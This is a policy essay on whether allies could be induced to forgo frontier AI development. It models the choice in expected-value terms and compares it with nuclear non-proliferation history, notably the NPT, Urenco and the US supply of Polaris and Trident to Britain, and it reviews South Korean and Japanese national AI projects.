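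Defence pacts as a whole had no measurable effect on military spending. But states that had a pact with a democracy spent about 5% less, after controlling for the size of the economy, current wars, rivals' military spending and the state's own type of government. The gap widens with time because each year's budget depends mostly on the previous one. After twenty years, a state with a democratic ally spends an estimated 39% less than a state without allies. The result held after separate controls for NATO membership and for an alliance with the United States.

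Cause and effect could run the other way, since states that do not want to spend much on defence have more reason to look for allies. DiGiuseppe and Poast found signs of this, but the reduction in spending persisted when they estimated military spending and alliance membership jointly. States allied with non-democracies tended to spend more, but much of that pattern seems to come from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, where Moscow could influence members' budgets by coercion.

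DiGiuseppe and Poast assume that democracies are more reliable allies, and admit that theories of why are weak. One explanation is that a legislature usually ratifies a defence treaty, which makes it hard for the next government to drop. Their data end in 2001, long before the United States threatened to leave NATO in 2026, so the data cannot show how much allies would rearm once they doubt American protection. Spending less on arms is also different from giving up a weapon altogether. Even a well-protected state needs some forces of its own to hold out until its ally arrives.

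They also explain why states would want to spend less on arms, borrowing the economists Nordhaus and Tobin's word for defence spending, "regrettables". A sensible country buys defence for security and would happily go without tanks if it could be just as secure. But a country might still want to build frontier AI even if it could have the same security without it.

### A condition for accepting

Suppose that a guarantor makes a state an offer which the state loses if it develops the technology. The state should accept if

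p·Sa + q·Eu ≥ Sd + Ed − C

The left side is the value of forgoing the technology. Sa is the security the ally provides, and p is the chance that the ally would actually defend the state. Eu is the economic benefit of using the ally's technology (the user gains), and q is the chance that access lasts. The right side is the value of developing the technology. Sd is the security the state's own version would provide, Ed is the full economic gain from making and using it, and C is the cost, including diplomatic trouble.

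The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. In the nuclear case, the economic terms drop out because neither a bomb nor a promise of protection makes a country richer. Suppose the ally's protection is worth 10 and the state's own bomb is worth 9, since a great power has a larger arsenal than a medium-sized state could build. The bomb costs 3, and the state thinks there is an 80% chance (p = 0.8) that its ally would come to its aid. Forgoing the bomb is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and building it is worth 9 − 3 = 6, so the state accepts the offer. It would keep accepting until p fell below 0.6.

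The margin shrinks if the alliance also reduces the state's autonomy or exposes it to entrapment. If this loss is 1 unit, forgoing is worth 7, and the state would accept only if p is at least 0.7. The loss stays at 1 as p falls, because an unreliable ally brings the same risk of entrapment as a reliable one.

### Adding the economic gains

For frontier AI, the security values can stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the economic terms and the cost. Suppose building the technology brings economic gains of 12 and using a partner's version brings 7. The difference of 5 is the producer gains: profits, taxes, skills and bargaining power. Real estimates of these quantities vary widely. The cost rises to 5 because a state must keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier. Access, like protection, has an 80% chance of lasting.

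Developing frontier AI is now worth 9 + 12 − 5 = 16. Forgoing it is worth 8 for protection plus 5.6 for access, or 13.6, so the state refuses. The table shows what happens when the guarantor makes its offer more reliable.

| Offer | p | q | Forgoing | Developing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some doubt about both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 16 | Refuse |
| Perfect guarantee | 1 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 16 | Refuse |
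| Fully secure access | 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | Refuse |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 17 | 16 | Accept |

With these numbers, neither a perfect guarantee nor fully secure access is enough on its own. If protection and access are equally reliable, the state accepts only if it puts the chance of each at 94% or higher, whereas it would have given up the bomb with p at only 0.6.

The comparison has so far assumed that a state that tries to build frontier AI succeeds, which most states would have reason to doubt. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the state with something worth 6 before costs, such as a weaker model and some trained engineers, and that the guarantor has withdrawn its offer. If s is the state's chance of success, trying is worth 21s + 6(1 − s) − 5, or 15s + 1. This exceeds the 13.6 from the guarantor's original offer only if s is above 0.84. A state that put its chance at 50% would expect 8.5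 from trying and should readily accept the offer.

This makes the bargain look much more feasible, because few governments could honestly put their chance of success at 84%. But the threshold depends on how useful a second-rate model is. If a failed attempt were worth 12 instead of 6, the state would refuse whenever its chance of success was above 73%. The states most likely to accept are also the least likely to reach the frontier, so the guarantor gains little from their restraint unless it worries that several weak programmes could combine into a strong one.

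### Protection has to depend on restraint

The condition assumes that a state loses its ally's protection if it develops the technology. If the ally would stay anyway, the protection is worth p·Sa on both sides and cancels out. In the nuclear example, the state would then build the bomb, because building it while keeping the ally is worth 8 + 6 = 14 and forgoing it is worth 8. A better guarantee would not change that decision.

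This assumes that a bomb is worth as much to a protected state as to an unprotected one, which is unlikely. If the ally already provides most of the security the state wants, a bomb of its own might add only 2 units and still cost 3, so the state would not build one. This probably explains the spending cuts that DiGiuseppe and Poast found. But the same reasoning does not carry over to AI. Even if protection were unconditional and the state's own model added no security, developing it would be worth 8 + 12 − 5 = 15, against 13.6 for forgoing it.

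A guarantor that keeps up both protection and access whatever the state does also reduces what the state loses by failing. If a failed attempt left the state with the original 13.6 minus the cost of trying, the state would try whenever it judged its chance of success to be above about 68%, even if success were still worth only 21.

An ally may also doubt a threat to withdraw protection. In the nuclear example, if the bomb is worth 9 with or without an ally, the state will forgo it only if it thinks the chance of losing protection is at least 75%. Guarantors often have reasons to stay. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that powerful states protect much weaker ones partly to keep trade with them safe from interference. That motive would remain after the ally had trained a frontier model.

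Snyder's work shows why it is hard to make both the promise and the threat believable. A weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, because the ally fears losing that state's support. But ambiguity also lowers p, which makes the offer less attractive.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows a state only to accept or refuse. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, argues that American allies can also use what he calls demand evasion, in which an ally avoids answering a repeated demand without provoking punishment. A government asked to forgo frontier AI could keep the question under review for years while its companies continued to train models. This would be easier because the word "frontier" is vague.

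Allies can also reduce their dependence without leaving the alliance. *With or without you* (2025) starts from the observation that junior allies will trade some autonomy for protection but still try to limit their dependence on the protector. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* describes core American allies tightening ties to Washington while signing treaties and arms deals with one another. Several allies could similarly share the cost of an AI model, which would lower C for each.

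Bargaining among allies would also change the values. If Britain refused the offer and built a good model, Japan might buy access from Britain, and forgoing development would no longer tie Japan so closely to the United States. Each ally might also wait to see what the others get before accepting. The guarantor could add money or a share of the profits to its original offer. In the example it would need to add 2.4 units, and whether it would do so depends on how much it values the ally's restraint.

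The values also change over time. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, cites figures by the political scientist Brian Blankenship showing that alliances formed among other states between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, compared with more than forty for the American alliances formed after the Second World War. Small yearly risks add up over such periods. If access has a 5% chance of ending in any one year, it has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. To keep q at 0.8 for a decade, the yearly risk would have to be about 2%.

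A state that loses its guarantor after ten years can begin a weapons programme late and still build a bomb that deters, but one that has trained no frontier models in that time would have to catch up with companies that had kept improving theirs and had hired some of its engineers. The model treats the choice as a one-time decision, so it understates the risk of accepting a guarantee.

The model also leaves out prestige, which would add to the value of developing the technology. In the nuclear example, prestige worth more than 2 units would be enough to make the state build, and for de Gaulle's France it was probably worth more than that.

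## Why a military guarantee does not replace the economic gains

A government that builds nuclear weapons pays for them out of taxes and earns no income from them. Nuclear research did produce a commercial technology, the power reactor, but a country could run reactors without owning a bomb. When West Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons, they gave up some security and prestige but no commercial opportunities, so an American promise of protection made up for most of what they lost.

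A developer can sell a frontier AI model as soon as it is finished. The model that finds flaws in an enemy's computer systems can often also write software for a bank, so a state cannot give up the dangerous model and keep selling the useful one. Asking Britain or South Korea not to train frontier models is more like asking West Germany in 1969 to give up power reactors than warheads.

### User gains and producer gains

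An ally can get the gains from using AI with any good model, whoever trained it. For example, a hospital can read scans faster, and a small firm can get software it could not have afforded to commission.

Producer gains go only to countries that make models, not to those that subscribe to them. These gains include profits, taxes, skills and orders for local suppliers. Making models also brings bargaining power, because a country whose model others need can ask for something in return.

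Estimates of the gains from using AI differ widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which is near the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the American economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise of roughly 0.66% over the decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035.

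Others expect much more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. In November 2025 Anthropic, which has an interest in a high number, studied conversations with its own model and estimated 1.8 points a year for the United States. In January 2026 it lowered this to 1.0 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which the model fails. Over ten years, the estimates range from less than 1% to nearly 20%. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how fast firms will adopt it, though the estimates also do not all measure the same thing.

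The OECD also expects the gains in several other G7 countries to be up to 50% smaller because of their mix of industries and slower adoption. On this evidence, an ally's gains from using AI depend mostly on what its own firms do with it.

Producer gains are far more concentrated. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. A smaller Menlo survey six months earlier had put their combined share at 77%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and surveys American firms, so its figures may overstate the shares of both Anthropic and American companies in general. But the analysts Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, also expect Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of new computing capacity, because selling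 access to frontier models earns the highest return on that capacity.

### The case that renunciation is cheap

A state loses nothing by giving up producer gains it was never going to earn. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that only the United States and China have the capital, energy, chips and talent to compete at the frontier. He calls model development "a low-margin, winner-takes-all element of the AI stack". He warns that a medium-sized country might spend a few hundred million on a national model, hear that the project is going well, and put off negotiating for access until it is too late. It may also push its own firms and officials to use a worse product, and so lose user gains as well.

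The record so far supports him. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions in domestic AI, but none has a model that performs comparably to the leading American or Chinese ones, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney.

Inventors also seem to keep little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. As a rough calculation, if AI raises world output of about $115 trillion by 1.5% and its makers keep 2.2% of the gain, they earn about $38 billion a year. A South Korean industry that won a tenth of this, which would be a remarkable success, would earn $3.8 billion. A 1.5% rise in South Korea's own output of about $1.8 trillion would be worth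 $27 billion, about seven times as much. If producer gains are that small next to user gains, the state in the earlier worked example would accept the offer it refused there, even with the same doubts.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on spreading new technology through the economy than on leading a new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals, a new industry, in the late nineteenth century. The United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but was slower than the United States to adopt computers across its economy. If AI follows the same pattern, an ally should care more about training many people to apply AI than about having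 a company that builds it.

In Ding's cases, a factory that bought a machine tool kept it. AI may differ, because a developer can revoke access to a model that runs on its servers. Because of this risk, Leicht recommends that a country's close allies keep a second-rate developer going, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. If several American allies promised to train nothing near the frontier, they might have to give up that fallback too.

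Nordhaus's figure is also an average, and some winners gain far more. South Korea makes much of the world's memory, the chips that hold data for AI processors, and the AI boom has brought its government far more tax than it expected. Parliament set up a Future Fund to spend the excess semiconductor revenue (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The government had proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won, about a fifth the size of the annual budget.

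This example also supports the argument that a state could give up frontier AI at little economic loss, because a promise not to train frontier models would not restrict memory chip production. South Korea would keep its largest producer gains from AI. Britain and France have no chip industry of that size, so they would lose a larger share of their potential earnings. Whether the models themselves will be profitable is still disputed. Leicht's low margins and Kan and colleagues' high returns could both be right if the leading developers earn a great deal and the rest lose money. In that case, a state's producer gains from models would depend almost entirely on its chance of catching up.

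### What allies kept when they gave up the bomb

Industrial countries without nuclear weapons also feared that the NPT would shut them out of what looked in the 1960s like the energy business of the future. The most common type of reactor needs enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for a bomb. The negotiators addressed the countries' fear with Article IV, which calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and commits the parties to exchange equipment, materials and information for it.

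West Germany wanted more than a military guarantee. Its industry worried that international inspectors would take trade secrets while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, declaring that it must not hamper civil nuclear research and industry. It ratified the treaty only in May 1975, after the European Community had negotiated an arrangement that kept its own nuclear inspectors in a central role. Japan held out for equally good terms.

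Weeks after ratifying the NPT, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had not joined the treaty, and the United States objected strongly. West Germany refused to cancel the contract, although in 1977 it promised to export no more reprocessing plants. Brazil finished only one of the eight reactors.

Enrichment was the most valuable part of the fuel business, and the United States dominated it in the West. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, one day before the NPT came into force. They agreed to jointly develop the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and set up a company, Urenco, to sell the enriched fuel. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it today, and two German utilities own the rest. A joint committee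 of the three governments supervises safeguards and exports. European governments also pooled their efforts on Airbus and Galileo.

Urenco became one of the world's largest suppliers of enriched uranium and runs the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico. The partnership gave West Germany an industry that could in principle make bomb material, with two allies overseeing it. But the technology leaked in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. A guarantor that shares production of a dangerous technology has to accept some risk of such leaks.

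The same issue arose when the United States pressed Japan directly over its reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo. Japan had almost no energy of its own and hoped to reuse the plutonium in its spent fuel. Much of that fuel came from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. In April 1977, with the plant nearly ready to start, President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and urged other countries to hold back as well. Japan refused. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could run for two years and process up to 99 tonnes of fuel while they studied methods that would not produce pure plutonium. The United States then extended the permission several times, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for thirty years.

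South Korea did worse than Japan. It cancelled its French reprocessing plant in 1976 and spent decades asking the United States for the rights that Japan had. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Washington could evidently make its ally wait, but fifty years of American protection did not end South Korea's interest in the industry.

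West Germany and Japan depended on American forces about as heavily as any country could, and both gave up nuclear weapons. Yet neither gave up its civil nuclear industry, even when Washington pressed. The profits they were bargaining over often never came. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Japan's Tokai plant has also shut. But governments bargain over the gains they expect, so even if an economist could show that frontier AI will earn South Korea very little, that might not change South Korean policy.

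### What South Korea and Japan are paying for

South Korea started a competition in 2025 to develop a national model that would reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. By August 2026 the best Korean entry, from a startup called Motif, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The other three Korean models scored 37, 35 and 31, and Motif was eliminated after experts and users gave it lower marks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The government responded with a plan to put another 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier project, with companies adding matching funds, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5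 bil. frontier AI project next year*. In December parliament gave the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports. The ministry had requested the same total with the project included, so the project probably survived.

Japan is paying Noetra, a company with 44 investors led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to build a model that runs robots and other machines. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the state's commitment at one trillion yen, with 387.3 billion in the first year. Memory chips have since become much more expensive and the yen has fallen, so the cost may reach 1.8 trillion, according to Nikkei Asia figures relayed by 孙 (2026) in *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增*, a report in China's Global Times. The state is paying nearly all of it, since the 44 investors have put in only about one billion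 yen. Noetra is just starting on its first model, so it has no test scores yet. Rakuten (2025) reported that its own model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 8.88 to 8.67 on a Japanese conversation test, but Rakuten chose the comparison, and GPT-4o was already a year and a half old. The top five models in Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language* ranking all come from Google and Anthropic.

South Korea and Japan are both under the American security umbrella but still want AI models of their own, partly because they fear dependence. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants a national frontier model so that the country does not become subordinate to others, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). A dependable promise of access might ease some of that fear. But both countries also have commercial motives. Nam reports that Seoul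 chose to take equity in its project so that the public would share the returns. In Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, Noetra's chief executive gives industrial competitiveness as a main aim.

The low scores make these projects look like poor investments. They also mean that a promise to stay away from the frontier might forbid little of what either country does today, so each would mostly be giving up an ambition. However, Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif trained its model with a team of fewer than thirty people and about $15 million of computing, including experiments, and they rate it the best open-weight model from outside China. If a second-rate model costs so little, a government loses little by trying and failing, so it has less reason to accept an offer.

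### What an offer would have to contain

A guarantor that wanted to compensate an ally for lost producer gains could start by offering a share of its AI developers' revenue. South Korea's 4.7 trillion won is a rough minimum for the compensation, since its government is willing to spend that much for a chance at those gains. For an American developer with sales of $50 billion a year, matching that sum over five years would take 1.4% of revenue. If a dozen states that could plausibly train a frontier model each asked for the same, the total would be about 17%. Developers would be very unlikely to pay this voluntarily, so Washington would have to pay them, tax them or order them to do it.

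Data centres are another possible inducement. They bring construction work, local taxes and contracts for power companies, and they give the host government some control over the machines on its soil. But allies already get data centres without promising anything in return. The Australian firm AirTrunk plans to invest three trillion yen in Japan (The Business Times, *AirTrunk plans about US$20 billion for Japan data centre buildout*), and the Japanese power company Jera is negotiating with Anthropic and Meta about building there (ABC Color, *Jera negocia con Anthropic y Meta para construir centros de datos*, 2026). South Korea has announced a $919 billion data-centre plan, and Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. To turn such investment into an inducement, Washington would have to stop its companies from building in allied countries that train their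 own frontier models, and the companies would resist because they need the capacity.

Procurement could preserve some skills and suppliers. *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, from Japan's Digital Agency, sets out a plan to use government purchasing to create steady demand for domestic models, beginning with three from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. A guarantor could promise to buy an ally's chips, robots or specialised software on a similar scale, and the guarantor's AI developers could open research laboratories in the ally's cities. This would keep engineers working on AI, though they might not learn to train the largest models.

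American firms would also lose business if allies accepted. Of South Korea's 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. Japan's 27,500 chips would cost about $1.5 billion, not counting other expenses, based on a Morgan Stanley price estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia needs national AI projects because it would otherwise depend on a handful of large customers. If the American government persuaded its allies to forgo frontier AI, it would therefore be asking its most important chip company to give up sales.

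Equity could make up for more of an ally's lost gains than revenue payments do. A stake in a frontier developer would give the ally a share of future profits, and a board seat might also give it some say in who receives access. Urenco shows that allies will accept joint control of a dangerous technology when they own part of the company and keep plants at home. But West Germany still enriched uranium under that arrangement. Allies that owned part of a frontier developer in the same way would give up separate national models and continue to produce frontier AI together.

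## Privileged access in practice: US nuclear supply to Britain

The United States has shared nuclear weapons technology on a large scale only with Britain. It supplies the missiles for Britain's nuclear submarines and many parts of the warheads, and the two countries' weapons laboratories exchange designs. This is the closest precedent for privileged access to frontier AI, but Britain got this access after building its own bomb, so it was not a reward for forgoing nuclear weapons.

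### Cut off, then let back in

British scientists worked on the wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs, under agreements that Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt made in 1943 and 1944. The second agreement promised that full collaboration would continue after the war. Few members of Congress knew about this promise when Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which made it illegal to give classified atomic information to any foreign country. Cooperation stopped immediately, as Asia Times recounts.

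Britain went ahead alone, and William Penney, who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, led the design of a bomb that Britain tested off Australia in October 1952. It exploded with the force of about 25,000 tons of TNT. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb, in November 1957, was about seventy times as powerful, based on the yields in Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

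In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. The Economist's *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026) notes that they signed only after the shock of Sputnik and after Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb. Those two events were a month apart, so the timing does not show which mattered more, but the law did make capability a condition. Canada, which had also contributed to the wartime project but then chose not to build a bomb, received no weapon designs, only American warheads that stayed under American control.

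At the first meeting of American and British scientists in 1958, the Americans described several weapons in detail, including their size, weight, shape and yield and the amount of nuclear material in each. Dombey's source for this, in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, is minutes that the United States seems to have declassified by mistake. He argues that Britain has built its bombs to an American design ever since.

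### Giving up the missile

The 1958 agreement did not cover the missiles to carry the warheads. Britain was developing its own missile, Blue Streak, but its cost kept rising. It also took minutes to fuel and stood at a fixed site, so a Soviet strike might destroy it before launch. The government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960 and chose to rely on Skybolt, a missile the United States was developing. British bombers could have fired Skybolt from beyond the reach of most Soviet air defences.

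Less than three years later, the United States cancelled Skybolt too. President Kennedy met Prime Minister Harold Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962. According to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy explained that Skybolt would be late and over budget, and that the United States had other weapons it could use. He offered to keep developing it if Britain paid half of the remaining cost. Macmillan declined because he doubted it would succeed, and he also turned down another American missile, Hound Dog. The two then agreed that Britain could buy Polaris, which American submarines already carried.

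Britain's plans depended on a weapon that Washington dropped because the United States no longer needed it, not to punish Britain. An ally that relies on a partner's AI model runs a similar risk, because a developer may retire the model for commercial reasons even when relations between the governments are excellent.

Britain recovered partly because it had something to offer. It made its own warheads, and since 1961 it had let American Polaris submarines use a base in Scotland. Kennedy also had reason not to humiliate a close ally whose government was in trouble at home.

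The Nassau terms committed the United States to supply Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO. Both governments promised to work towards the multilateral fleet that Washington later hoped would satisfy West Germany. Macmillan kept the right to use the submarines independently when "supreme national interests" were at stake.

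Critics immediately asked who would decide when that was. The Spectator (1962) argued that if Washington decided, Britain had given up its independent deterrent, and if London decided, the NATO assignment meant little. Conservative members of parliament had similar doubts, according to Time's *The Allies After Nassau*. In practice the decision has stayed with the British prime minister.

Time magazine expected the submarines in 1970 at the earliest, but the first went on patrol in 1968. Britain has not built a long-range ballistic missile since. The sales agreement does not forbid it to build one, but buying was much cheaper. A guarantor may therefore be able to get an ally to drop a technology without asking for a promise, if the guarantor's own product is good enough that the ally's government stops funding a rival. This could work on the government-funded AI projects in Japan and South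 Korea. It would work less well on private developers, which may carry on after their government loses interest.

### The price and the conditions

Under the UK government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), Britain paid the same contract prices for missiles as the US Navy, plus a share of overheads and a 5% levy towards research and development. Britain also received the launching, fire-control and navigation equipment, and the technical documents needed to operate and repair everything. It could manufacture parts itself, but only as needed for maintenance, repair and modification.

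Each government had to share later improvements to the system with the other. Britain could not let any third party use the missiles or see the documents without American consent, and it had to protect the secrets roughly as well as the United States did. The agreement has no end date.

In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident I, a newer American missile, to replace Polaris. Time's *Thatcher buys American* put the programme at $11.8 billion over fifteen years, including $2.5 billion for the missiles. Even with an ally supplying the missiles, Britain expected to spend the rest, almost 80% of the total, on submarines and warheads it would build itself.

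In October 1981 the United States changed missiles again. President Reagan decided that the US Navy would develop the larger Trident II and told Britain it could buy it, according to the Reagan Library (1982). If Britain had stayed with Trident I, it would have had to maintain the older missile after the United States had moved to the new one. Britain switched to Trident II in March 1982, which wasted about £18 million in payments to American suppliers, according to a government estimate in Hansard.

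The new terms were generous. In a letter to his British counterpart, the American secretary of defense, Weinberger (1982), replaced the percentage levy with a fixed contribution of $116 million, adjusted for inflation. The United States waived the remaining charges except for an administrative fee. In return, British forces would operate Rapier air-defence missiles at American air bases in Britain. British companies could also compete with American ones for subcontracts on the entire Trident II programme. Britain expected to spend over 55% of the capital cost at home, according to Hansard (1982).

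A similar price would be hard to offer for AI. The American government was already paying for Polaris and Trident for its own navy, so it could sell them to an ally at cost plus a small levy without losing money. AI models belong to companies that have to recover their research spending from customers. A developer that charged allied governments only the cost of running a model, plus 5%, would recover very little of that spending.

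### Could Britain fire without the United States?

Britain has four Vanguard-class submarines and keeps one at sea at all times. Their Trident missiles come from a pool at Kings Bay in Georgia that the US and British navies share, and they return there every few years for maintenance. The Economist says Britain leases these missiles, while others say it owns them. The difference is small in practice, because Britain paid for a number of missiles but does not get the same ones back.

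The British warhead, Holbrook, is related to the American W76. The United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons between 2020 and 2023, according to Nuclear Information Service figures cited by The Economist. The United States also supplies tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive power and has to be replenished because it decays. American companies provide the navigation and fire-control systems for Britain's next class of submarines, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026).

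The British government says none of this compromises its independence. In March 2025 a Downing Street spokesman called the deterrent "completely operationally independent" (Hughes, 2025, *UK plays down concerns Trump could undermine UK's nuclear deterrent*). UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* explains that only the prime minister can authorise a launch, the order goes through British communications, and the United States has no lock or veto. A submarine can also operate alone for months. A naval officer told The Economist that the missiles do not need GPS, the American satellite navigation system.

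Asia Times claims that the United States could effectively switch off the British deterrent. The evidence suggests that the United States could not block a launch order, but it could let the force decay, because Britain could not maintain its missiles for long without Kings Bay.

Estimates vary of how long Britain could maintain its nuclear force without American help. The Economist reckons that Britain could keep one submarine's missiles at sea and another set ready to relieve it, which might sustain the force for "a few years". BASIC's *The Trident Commission* describes a cross-party inquiry led by two former defence secretaries and a former Liberal Democrat leader. According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, the inquiry's 2014 report gave the force a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years" if all American cooperation stopped. The estimates may differ because of different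 assumptions about how long the navy would trust missiles that had missed their maintenance.

Even the longer estimate would give Britain nowhere near enough time to build a replacement. A 2013 government review estimated that a new Trident warhead would take 17 years and a cruise missile warhead 24. The Economist notes that critics contested both figures and that a crash programme would probably be quicker. Lord West, a former head of the navy, cites estimates of 15 to 25 years and up to £120 billion for a fully sovereign system, according to Forces News' *Nato faces risk of nuclear gap if US support wanes*. Britain could therefore lack a working deterrent for a decade or more after a cut-off, unless another ally helped. France offered to share a warhead design in 1990, but Britain declined. In August 2026 Germany was reportedly considering helping to fund the British force, according to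 LBC's *Germany could 'help fund Trident' in bid to end Europe's reliance*.

### Why supply has continued

The United States has not cut off this supply since 1958, and in 2024 the two governments made the agreement permanent. Before then, they had to renew the article on transfers of nuclear material and equipment periodically, recently every ten years. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) identifies the removal of the article's expiry date as the main change. The two governments will settle any disagreement by consultation alone, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, so Britain could not go to court to enforce the agreement. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) warns that Washington could ignore the agreement, or threaten to, as leverage.

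The United States would also lose from a break. Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) argues that British scientists check and challenge the work of American weapons laboratories, and that Russia has to worry about a second government that could decide to retaliate. Britain might also close bases such as Fairford and Diego Garcia to American forces. The article accepts that Britain gains more from the relationship, but ending it would harm the United States much more than dropping a customer harms an ordinary supplier.

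Dependence also limits British choices in less obvious ways. Dombey argues that Britain does not need a new warhead but has to make one because the US Navy wants the W93 in the mid-2030s, and that nobody in Britain helped set its specifications. An official quoted in The Economist was happier with Britain's own version, Astraea, and said Britain had got what it needed from the Americans.

### The French refusal

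Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms after Nassau. The offer was less useful to France, which had neither a warhead suitable for the missile nor a submarine to launch it. Charles de Gaulle refused in January 1963, saying, in Dombey's account, that France could not trust the United States and had to make nuclear decisions for itself. France sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1972, nearly four years after Britain, and still makes its own missiles and warheads. Secret American help in the 1970s also followed capability, since France by then had both a bomb and missiles.

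France does not seem to be paying a higher price for independence today. In *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning*, Case (2026), a former head of the British civil service, expects nuclear forces to take 20 to 25% of Britain's defence budget over the coming years, compared with 13% in France. But he blames the British figure on three decades of neglect, during which shipyards and weapons factories decayed while France kept investing. Britain would have needed those facilities whoever made its missiles. France also had to pay to create a missile industry in the 1960s, and a state starting now would face that cost too. The comparison mainly shows that American supply covered a fairly small part of what Britain had to spend.

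### Three forms of access to AI

An ally could use a partner's frontier AI on the developer's servers, run the model weights in its own data centres, or develop models jointly with the partner.

| Form of access | Nearest nuclear arrangement | Who controls daily use | What the ally has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | American warheads on allied soil | Developer or its government | Nothing, possibly within hours |
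| Weights in the ally's data centres | Polaris and Trident | Ally | The current model, but no successor |
| Joint development | The wartime project and the 1958 agreement | Depends on who holds the weights | Engineers who know how to build a model |

Placing the model's weights in the ally's own data centres would most resemble the Polaris sale. The ally would run the model itself and adapt it with its own data, as Britain put its own warheads on American missiles. To match the 1963 terms, the guarantor would also have to promise later versions and the documents needed to modify them, and the ally would have to promise not to pass the weights on.

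The comparison between missiles and model weights is imperfect. Missiles need maintenance, while weights do not wear out, although the chips that run them do. But a model loses much of its value in competition or cyber defence once rivals have a better one, whereas an old missile remains useful as long as it can reach its target. An ally cut off from new models might feel the effects within a year or two. Theft also matters more, because someone who copies the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, rather than gaining a single missile. A guarantor would probably hesitate longer to hand over weights than the United States did to supply Polaris.

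An ally with server access to frontier AI would be in a weaker position than Britain was. It would be as if the Polaris missiles had stayed on American submarines and an American crew had fired them at London's request. The Spectator asked who decides in an emergency, and with server access the supplier would decide. The ally would also have only hours to respond to a cut-off, while Britain would have months or years.

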